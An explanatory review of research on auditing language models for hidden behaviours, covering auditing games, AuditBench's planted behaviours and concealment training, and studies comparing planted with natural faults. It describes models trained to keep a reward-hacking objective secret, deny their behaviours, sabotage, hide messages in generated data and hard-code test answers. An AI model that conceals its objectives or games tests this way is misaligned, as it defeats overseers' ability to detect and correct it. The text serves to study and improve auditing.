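An unwanted behaviour in a large language model may have no fixed trigger for a trojan detector to find, and the model's developers may not have thought to test for it. Researchers use auditing games to see whether an investigation would uncover such a behaviour. One team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and other people try to find it without knowing what it is.

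Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran such a game in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking and to keep that objective secret. Developers often train language models with an automatic rater that scores their replies, and a model that hacks the reward gets high scores by exploiting the rater's mistakes instead of giving better replies. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four found the objective.

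### Replacing the human teams

A game with four teams produces only four results, and the players can't repeat it once they know the answer. Comparing two tools would require a new group of people for each, but expert auditors are scarce and differ in skill. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* proposed using AI agents instead, meaning language models that can plan and use tools by themselves. Researchers can run any number of agents that start from the same point without knowing the answer. They can measure how much a tool helps by comparing the agents' success with and without it.

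In the game designed by Marks and colleagues, a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Extra attempts alone could explain this increase, since four independent runs with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time.

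The agents' success depended mainly on being able to search the model's training data and use interpretability tools, which examine its internal workings. An outside auditor may have neither. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another 2025 game, in which Taylor and colleagues found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

Anthropic also built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it collected.

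Anthropic acknowledges that it developed and tested its first agent on the same game. The agents also failed in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a person as much. Results from one hidden objective may not apply to others.

### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools on many models. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and had it play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most replies. Others appear only in certain contexts. For instance, one is giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another is favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

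The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways:

- **Example conversations.** They trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Documents.** They trained the model on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. The model reads descriptions of the behaviour instead of demonstrations, but it starts to behave that way when it plays PRISM-4.

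Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which a model hiding a real problem might not do. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained them not to admit it, using two methods. The simpler one used only examples of replies that don't reveal the behaviour. The other, called KTO, also used admissions as examples of what to avoid. In the first version of the benchmark, KTO reduced the share of test prompts on which models admitted their behaviour from about 51% to about 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to about 1% for models trained on conversations.

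The 56 models cover every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training. The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and in most settings it has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), not counting tool output, it narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the guesses with a description of the planted behaviour, and the run succeeds if any guess matches. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model in each of 13 settings, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

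### Which tools helped

Three of the tools change how the investigator gets text from the model. With prefilling, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues it. With user sampling, the model writes what the user might say. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation.

Each also comes in a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 different prompts, runs them all and returns the results. The table gives the average success rate over all 56 models.

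| What the investigator has besides chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (changing the model's activations to make it more honest) | 22.3% |

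The best tool, scaffolded text completion, has an uplift of 22.5 percentage points, but nearly all of this comes from the models trained on documents. On those models, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the simpler concealment training and 82.6% with KTO. Its overall average is 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour probably tends to produce similar ones when it continues raw text. The ranking of the tools therefore depends partly on the decision to plant half of the behaviours with documents.

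Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, whose training combined documents with the simpler concealment method. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, whose training combined conversations with KTO. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, and nine of the 12 did worse. With 224 runs per tool on these models, chance could easily produce a 2.1-point difference.

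AuditBench includes four white-box tools besides honesty steering. One steers the model towards responding as it does when a prefilled opening prompts it to confess. Sparse autoencoders break the model's activations into features that people can label, such as "AI governance". Activation oracles are language models trained to describe activations in words, and the logit lens shows which words rank as most likely partway through the model's processing.

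On the easiest models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and given the same concealment training, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. On the models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the rate by nearly four percentage points. Testing only the easiest models would have made white-box tools look generally useful.

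Some tools made a large difference for particular behaviours. The model that favours Anthropic's researchers acts normally until a user mentions working at Anthropic, so the investigator rarely discovered the favouritism by chatting. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. This identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on the conversation-trained version and 15 of 16 on the document-trained version, both with the simpler concealment training.

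Sparse autoencoders helped with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. On the easiest version, chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, sparse autoencoders in 8, activation oracles in 14, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion in 15 each. But this model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues used to develop their tools, including to choose how strictly to filter the autoencoder's output. All 12 had the simpler concealment training, which may partly explain why white-box tools did better on models with that training.

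### Why finding evidence is not enough

Running the investigator is expensive, so the researchers also tested each tool's output by itself. In one test, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether the output would point an auditor towards it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

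Investigators often use good tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it. Scaffolded text completion reliably brought out some behaviours in document-trained models, but on those same behaviours the investigator with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Investigators with prefilling often began the model's reply with words the model would probably have used anyway.

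Tools can also distract the investigator. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with only chat, and half of them used their questions to check ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Petri's conversations helped with a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, raising successes from 17 to 41 out of 64. But for a model that withholds information to protect animals, successes fell from 60 to 37. Honesty steering often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

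The third reason is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. One model, when given an impossible programming task, writes code that just returns the expected answers to the stated tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for memorised answers. Petri's summaries described another model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but investigators mistook this for excessive agreeableness.

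People who already know the answer will tend to overrate a tool when they test it. How much they overrate it also depends on the investigator who will use the tool, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents may need less scaffolding. Claude Haiku 4.5 was not the strongest model available even when they published the benchmark.

Scaffolding may also have helped for reasons unrelated to the techniques. Tool outputs don't count towards the 25,000-token limit, so one short request can return 100 replies, whereas the investigator has to write every prompt itself when it uses a plain tool. The model that writes the prompts is also told, unlike the investigator, that the behaviour relates to general AI safety concerns and isn't simply harmful or toxic. None of the 13 settings offers ordinary chat in batches of 100, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from text completion,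 user sampling and prefilling, and how much from asking the audited model many more questions.

### What counts as a success

Allowing ten guesses makes success easier. Someone who had the list of 14 behaviours could pick ten at random and include the right one 71% of the time. The investigator doesn't have the list, but flattery and self-promotion are obvious things to suspect in a chatbot, and they are among the behaviours it found most reliably by chatting. The judge's instructions prevent some lucky matches by requiring a guess to capture the core of the behaviour. To measure how often lucky matches still occur, researchers could run the investigator on the original Llama model and compare its guesses with all 14 behaviours.

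The scoring did not penalise the investigator for wrong guesses, although a developer who received ten guesses would have to check them all. False alarms would be hard to count, as they were with blindspots in photographs, because Llama 3.3 already had behaviours that nobody had planted and the researchers did not remove them. A guess that did not match the planted behaviour could therefore still be correct.

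Planting a behaviour can also have side effects. Sheshadri and colleagues compared three of their finished models with the original and found that the finished models sometimes made up facts, such as the number of parameters in PRISM-4, and wandered off topic. An investigator that reported these problems would be right but would get no credit.

Some models in the first version of the benchmark had a fault that nobody had planted. After finishing a reply, they went on to write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues found this by having a language model search 11,060 investigation transcripts for unplanted behaviours. The fault appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all of them from models trained with KTO. It was caused by a mistake in the KTO data, where on average 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers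 corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. In a targeted test of the worst model, the share of replies flagged for this fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

AuditBench also gives the investigator information that a real auditor would lack. The investigator learns from its instructions, and from reminders throughout the investigation, that the researchers have planted a specific behaviour, so it has good reason to keep looking when everything seems normal. In a real audit there may be nothing to find, and the auditor has to decide when to stop. AuditBench has no sound models on which to count false alarms.

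*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller game that also included benign models. A person working with an automated agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two benign ones. Coin tosses would classify all five correctly only one time in 32. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Two benign models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate, because a method that wrongly flags half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

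### Did the faults take?

An investigator can't find a behaviour that training failed to plant, so Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each model showed its intended behaviour. They generated 50 scenarios per model, designed to bring the behaviour out. A language model rated the responses on a ten-point scale, and a score of 5 or more counted as showing the behaviour. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

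This standard is lenient because it sets no minimum rate or difference from the original. A model that showed its behaviour in 12% of scenarios would pass if the original showed it in 10%. The researchers also generated the scenarios with much the same system that produced the example conversations, so the check resembled the training for half of the models. Researchers who inject faults into classifiers usually require a statistically significant change of some minimum size.

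Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, applied a stricter check. They used a second set of models that Sheshadri and colleagues had made from Qwen3 14B, a smaller language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Before testing their own auditing method, they preregistered two criteria, meaning that they committed to them in advance:

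1. The model must show its behaviour in more than 50% of its replies to prompts that should trigger it.
2. The difference between this rate and the original Qwen3 14B's rate must be clearly above 20 percentage points. The lower end of its 95% confidence interval has to exceed 20.

Suppose a model shows its planted behaviour on 60 of 100 prompts and the original model shows it on 30 of 100. The difference is 30 points, but its confidence interval runs from about 17 to 43, so the model fails because the lower end is below 20. With the same rates on 200 prompts each, the interval would start just above 20 and the model would pass.

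The prompts put each model in a context where its planted behaviour should appear. For the model that favours Anthropic's researchers, a user who works at Anthropic asks whether an obviously flawed safety test is good enough to present to the board. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the replies to most of the prompts. Seven of the 13 models passed.

| Planted behaviour | Passed? |
|---|---|
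| Is sceptical of specific AI regulations | Yes |
| Withholds help that might harm animals | Yes |
| Gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers | Yes |
| Invents sources on AI safety | Yes |
| Encourages users to become emotionally attached to it | Yes |
| Defends the dignity of objects | Yes |
| Returns memorised answers to impossible programming tests | Yes |
| Hides messages about AI welfare in data it generates | No |
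| Agrees with users who are wrong | No |
| Flatters the user | No |
| Writes reward functions that an AI could exploit | No |
| Subtly favours Russia's interests | No |
| Subtly promotes itself | No |
| Becomes more enthusiastic during a conversation | Not screened |

Training may have failed to plant the other six behaviours firmly, but a model can fail this check for other reasons. If the original Qwen3 14B already agrees with mistaken users, a model trained to do so may not differ enough from it to pass. The scoring can also miss a behaviour. AuditBench's flattering model is supposed to flatter in a "sensible and appropriate way", but Kane and colleagues counted only unwarranted praise of poor work. A model that compliments the user and then points out the problems would behave as intended and still fail. The scoring can miss subtle behaviours too. The model that favours Russia gets no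 credit for a balanced answer with a neutral conclusion, even if its arguments lean slightly towards Russia.

The failures also don't show that the same behaviours are missing from the Llama models. Flattery and self-promotion both failed the check on Qwen, but the investigator found them reliably on Llama. The stricter check is still worth applying to Llama, especially to the models that combine conversations with KTO. All seven Qwen models that passed use this combination, and the Llama models that use it were the hardest to audit. If some of their behaviours are weak, part of the 22.2% success rate in auditing them reflects weak faults rather than good concealment or poor tools.

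Kane and colleagues tested their method, limited-parameter fine-tuning, on only the seven models that passed. An auditor briefly trains a model on examples of a suspected behaviour, but allows only a random subset of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has a related tendency should learn the behaviour faster than one that doesn't. For the model that is sceptical of regulation, the researchers used 200 examples that dismiss safety checks and call for the rapid release of powerful AI. The method distinguished all seven models from the original Qwen3 14B, most clearly when 10–20% of the trainable weights could change.

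Screening the models first is reasonable when testing whether the method can work at all, because a failure on a model without the behaviour would not show whether the method works. Preregistering the criteria also prevented the researchers from choosing models on which their method happened to succeed. But the screening removed the cases where a behaviour is rare, subtle or already common in the original model, which are the cases where an auditor is most likely to need help. The seven-out-of-seven result therefore applies only to strong planted behaviours, and even for those it is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 59%. If the method failed on all six excluded models, its success rate across all 13 would be 54%.

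Kane and colleagues say they have not established how often their method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The difference from the original Qwen3 14B could also have another explanation. All seven models had already been trained to behave oddly, which might make them learn any odd behaviour faster. Training the regulation sceptic and the defender of objects on each other's examples would help rule this out.

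## Whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones

Auditing tests measure how well tools find behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model. This training may leave other traces in the model, and a tool may detect those traces rather than the behaviour. Similarly, in ordinary software, Metallaxis ranked first on mutants, which it could undo by mutating the same statement again, but sixth on natural faults.

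Suppose researchers train a model on thousands of documents containing false facts about baking. The planted behaviour is bad advice about cakes, but the training may also shift the model's activations towards cakes all the time, even when it is processing a football report. A tool could detect this shift and correctly report "cakes". If another model had picked up the same false facts from a few bad web pages during its original training, there might be no such shift, and the tool might find nothing.

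### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such marks in 33 models with planted behaviours, which researchers often call "model organisms". Twenty of the models had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, and six played a guessing game with a secret word. The last favoured cats after training on sequences of numbers. For each model, the researchers did the following:

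1. Run the fine-tuned model and the original on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text.
2. Record both models' activations at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens.
3. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all the passages, separately for each of the five positions.

Suppose an activation contained two numbers instead of the hundreds or thousands in a real one. On one passage, the original model's activation is (1, 4) and the fine-tuned model's is (3, 4). On another, the activations are (5, 2) and (7, 3). The differences are (2, 0) and (2, 1), and their average is (2, 0.5). Because the passages have little in common, the average mostly reflects a shift that fine-tuning causes on any text.

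The researchers turned the average difference into words with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a prompt of repeated words so that the model's next word shows what the difference represents. For a model trained on false baking facts, the top results included "Culinary". They also added the difference to the model's activations while it answered everyday requests. When asked for a joke, a model trained on risky financial advice pitched high-growth stocks.

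They then gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the fine-tuned and original models. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
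| 50 prompts, no activation results | 39% | 1% |

For the models with false facts, naming the topic was enough for a grade of 2. Higher grades required specific facts, such as the wrong oven temperature. The method is therefore much better at identifying the topic of the training data than at describing what the model does wrong.

Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a constant bias towards cakes can reduce the model's loss. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the shift with the original model's values. This made all three fine-tuned models they tried worse at predicting their training documents, and two of them better at predicting unrelated text.

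Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. This supports the idea that the traces come from narrow fine-tuning, but it doesn't test whether the method could find an unwanted behaviour that arose during broad training. A useful control would be a model trained on accurate documents about cakes. If the tool also output "cakes" for that model, it would be detecting the training topic rather than the false facts.

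Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and added up to 80,000 passages from the web. Adding only 4,000 passages made a large difference, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But the extra text also made one of the three models, Llama 3.2 1B, learn the false facts less well, so some of the drop in that model may have come from a weaker behaviour.

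### Planting one behaviour in seven ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used several training methods to plant each of three harmless behaviours. The behaviours were repeating false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. To separate the effect of the training method from the strength of the behaviour, they adjusted the training so that models trained by different methods showed the same behaviour about equally often.

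The researchers trained finished models on example conversations, on documents, or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. They did each of these with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which gives six methods. For the seventh, they altered part of the data from a round of DPO that OLMo 2, a language model with public training data, had already been through, and ran that round again. This "integrated" method is closer to how a behaviour might arise naturally, because the relevant examples are scattered through a large and varied dataset.

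On prompts that should bring out the behaviour, nearly all versions showed it at a rate within six percentage points of the integrated version's. The exceptions were the OLMo models trained on documents about baking, which showed the behaviour slightly less often. The researchers also checked that the models rarely showed the behaviour in other contexts. They left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results because some of them revealed the behaviour in ordinary replies.

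The main comparison used four white-box tools: activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes between layers. The researchers also used the 61 trained models, and some models that were only instructed to show a behaviour, as teachers for 96 "students". Each student starts as a clean model of a different type and learns the behaviour from its teacher's replies. The table shows how often an investigator who didn't know the behaviour could identify it from an activation oracle's answers.

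| How the model got the behaviour | Identified |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods, average | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| From a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| From a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| From a teacher given DPO after it was finished | 6.0% |
| From a teacher given integrated DPO | 4.8% |

Activation oracles rarely worked on the integrated models but worked fairly often across all seven kinds, so an auditor's conclusion about them would depend on which kinds were tested. The integrated version also had the lowest or second-lowest score with steering for essentially every behaviour and type of model. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and sometimes the underlying model.

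Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain this, because training on the same data in a different order barely changed most scores. But Szablewski and colleagues repeated the training only for the baking behaviour. The tools generally scored poorly on that behaviour, so their scores had less room to vary.

The students also went through narrow fine-tuning, yet some were almost unreadable, so narrow fine-tuning is not enough by itself to make a behaviour easy to find. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of many training sets may be part of what makes planted behaviours easy to find. A student is trained only on its teacher's replies, in which the behaviour appears among ordinary writing.

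Mixing in unrelated data did not have the reliable effect that Minder and colleagues found. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour harder to identify in two, made it easier in two and made little difference in four. This may be because Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the behaviour equally strong, whereas in Minder and colleagues' experiment the behaviour could weaken as they added more text. The two studies also used different tools and, for some methods, different unrelated data.

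The integrated models are still not natural cases, since somebody put the behaviour there on purpose. All the models were small, with about a billion parameters, and the behaviours were simpler than deception or sabotage. Even so, the results make it hard to defend planting all of a benchmark's behaviours in one way.

### When planting hides the behaviour

Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studied 80 models from an earlier collection called Pando. Each model follows a hidden rule when making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. Pando's makers had trained some of the models to answer with a single word. When Wang and colleagues asked one of these to explain its decision, it gave no reason. An auditor would learn nothing by asking this model, but only because the training had damaged its ability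 to hold a conversation.

The researchers retrained all 80 models with DPO, using the same rules. This restored much of the lost ability, and the logit lens became better at revealing the rule, most of all in the models that had recovered the most. They found a similar pattern in 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. The logit lens revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

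These are correlations, and the 19 models share only three behaviours, so they are not 19 independent cases. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that planted behaviours are always easier to find than natural ones. A tool's score could be too high because the training left a readable trace, or too low because the training damaged the model.

Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the damage by averaging the weights of the trained and original models:

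new weight = (1 − *q*) × original weight + *q* × trained weight

With *q* = 0.7, a weight that training changed from 0.50 to 0.60 becomes 0.57. A lower *q* keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the behaviour.

### Explaining behaviours that nobody planted

A more direct approach is to test tools on natural behaviours. The difficulty is that nobody has a record of their causes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, got around this by changing the prompt and measuring whether the behaviour changed too. Their pipeline, CHIVE, has four steps:

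1. Give a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collect 30 replies to each.
2. Have a second language model read the replies, pick out unexpected behaviours, and write a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a reply shows the behaviour.
3. Have an AI agent propose causes and test them by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times, with 30 new replies for each edit.
4. Have another model judge how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

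In one case, a user had asked Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, to explain a program for an animation. The program contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies this number by 10, rounds down, and adds 2, so the result is a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` without changing the calculation.

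Further edits narrowed down the cause. With the names `upper` and `lower`, Gemma was wrong about 57% of the time, but with `multiplier` and `offset` it was right about 90% of the time. Removing the rest of the program made no real difference. Gemma apparently relied on the names `upper` and `lower`, which misleadingly suggest the ends of a range.

Karvonen and colleagues turned experiments like these into claims, each stating that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the cases in between. The false claims are not obviously false, because the agent had thought each one worth testing. They had 1,294 claims about Gemma after filtering out vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results they couldn't reproduce.

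### Three tools that made no difference

A language model read the conversation and each claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call one of three tools up to five times. Two of them, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, were also in AuditBench. The third, the natural language autoencoder, comes from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). It consists of two language models, one that describes an activation in words and one that tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

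All three had helped investigators in earlier auditing games. The table gives ROC-AUC scores for the claims about Gemma (0.5 is guessing).

| Model making the prediction | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

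None of the tools improved Gemini's predictions, and two made them clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result on a second model, Qwen3 8B, and on all 4,433 Gemma claims without the filters. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did having another AI model tune the prompts and settings overnight. All four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had good reason to want the tools to work.

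Claude changed its verdict on 10–16% of claims after using the natural language autoencoder, mostly to "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so these changes roughly cancelled out.

In one case from an earlier run, a user asked about the goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of an unrelated function. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned famous streamers. With these descriptions, the model making the prediction concluded that the default didn't matter. Without them, it had noticed where the name came from and answered correctly.

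Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that planted behaviours produce odd tool output and natural ones don't. If a model has a secret word, for instance, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the model but appears nowhere in the conversation. In the range error, the cause is already in the prompt, so a tool that reports "maximum" and "minimum" adds nothing unless it also reports that these names lead to the wrong answer. Across 479 true claims, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated only three times that the edited feature caused the behaviour.

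### Does the difference come from the planting?

This explanation fits the results, but the task changed too, so the experiment doesn't isolate planting as the cause. In an auditing game, an investigator has to discover an unknown behaviour. Here, the investigator started from a claim that included the behaviour and a possible cause, and only had to judge whether a particular edit would matter. A tool that is good at suggesting what to look for would have helped little.

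| | Find an unknown behaviour | Predict the effect of an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Auditing games, where some tools help | Needed for comparison |
| Natural behaviour | Needed for comparison | Karvonen and colleagues, no uplift |

Karvonen and colleagues also limited the tools to reading activations. They ruled out steering and other changes to the model's internals because these come close to running the experiment whose result the model is supposed to predict. The restriction is reasonable for a prediction test, but it excludes some methods that work on planted behaviours. For example, Minder and colleagues' method relies partly on steering and also needs the original model for comparison.

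Results on planted behaviours are also mixed. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped on average only with the easiest models. Some of the apparent gap between planted and natural behaviours may therefore come from comparing natural behaviours with the easiest planted ones.

Filling in the top right of the table would help settle this. For example, someone could show a predictor a reply from the AuditBench model that favours Anthropic's researchers and ask whether deleting the user's employer from the prompt would change the reply. If the tools helped with such questions but not with those about natural behaviours, the likely reason would be that the behaviour was planted. If they helped with neither, the likely reason would be the task itself.

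Karvonen and colleagues also note that some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without running them, so the best achievable score is unknown. They add that their method covers only causes that can be tested by editing a prompt, which anyone can do without an interpretability tool. They see the method as a stand-in for questions that are harder to check, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. They leave open whether activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it.

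The result is directly relevant, though, to a developer who wants to know why a model gave a particular odd reply. Reading the conversation carefully worked as well as reading it with any of the three tools.

### Planted hints and ordinary questions

Karvonen and colleagues mention another case in which a method did much better in a planted setting. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tried to make the reasoning that models write before answering reflect what influenced the answer. They rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict how the first would answer a changed version of the question.

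In one setting, the original question included a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the changed version left it out. In the other, more general setting, a language model wrote related questions, for instance by replacing "most" with "least". The method gained about 35 points with the planted hints and about 2 points with the related questions.

The gap is probably real, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. The second is ordinary accuracy. For the first, Hase and Potts used the geometric mean of two rates:

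G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

Suppose hints influence 35% of answers, and the second model never raises a false alarm. If the share of influenced answers it detects rises from 16% to 81%, the G-mean rises 50 points, from 40% to 90%, but ordinary accuracy rises only about 23 points, from about 71% to 93%. Hase and Potts also trained separate models for the two settings. In two of the four datasets with general questions, the gain came from changes in the models' answers, not from better reasoning.

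Hase and Potts found no transfer between planted hints and ordinary questions, and they call the hints "somewhat artificial". The hints were in the prompt, not in the model's weights, so traces of fine-tuning can't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that a planted hint gives the model one obvious influence to mention, while an ordinary question may have several that are hard to put into words.

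Transfer from natural behaviours to planted ones may be easier. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to predict the effects of edits on its own natural behaviours, then asked it whether removing a planted hint would change its answer. Before training, it answered yes almost every time, so its accuracy was 50%. Training raised this to about 65% on knowledge questions and over 85% on moral questions where the user had stated an opinion.

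### A natural fault traced to its source

Auditing tools have also helped investigate at least one natural fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian, Arabic or Korean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their natural language autoencoder to five of these conversations. In each, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model wrote anything in it. In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker.

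In the Russian case, the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne", so the word "vodka" wasn't needed to trigger the behaviour. The descriptions led them to the training data, where they found prompts translated into English paired with replies still in the original language. Training on such pairs teaches a model to answer some English prompts in another language. Unlike most unwanted behaviours in language models, this one is a fault even under the stricter definition, because somebody made a mistake in preparing the data and the model performed worse as a result.

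Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was needed. They wrote a description of the language switching that didn't mention its cause and asked two older models, ten times each, for their five best guesses at the cause. The models' training data predated the report on the case, so it could not have contained the answer. Claude Opus 4.1 listed the faulty data first in 9 of 10 attempts and among its first three guesses in all 10. Claude Opus 4.5 listed it first in 3 attempts and among its first three guesses in 6.

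This objection is fair, although the people who wrote the description knew the answer and may have unintentionally made it easier to guess. The guesses also need checking, and a tool can help by suggesting which one to check first. Researchers could test whether it does by giving the same natural fault to two groups of investigators, only one of which has the tool, and comparing how long they take to find the bad data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a similar comparison on the planted model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game, and agents with the autoencoder did better than agents without it.

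A study of the same behaviour in planted and natural form, at equal strength, would help most. Published studies of this kind are hard to find. The integrated models come closest, but they have no natural counterpart. The language switching might be a good place to start, because its cause is known and easy to reproduce. Researchers could add mismatched pairs to the training data of an open model such as OLMo 2, plant the same behaviour in a finished copy by narrow fine-tuning, and run the same tools on both. Both faults would still be injected, but the first would have the same cause as one that arose by accident.
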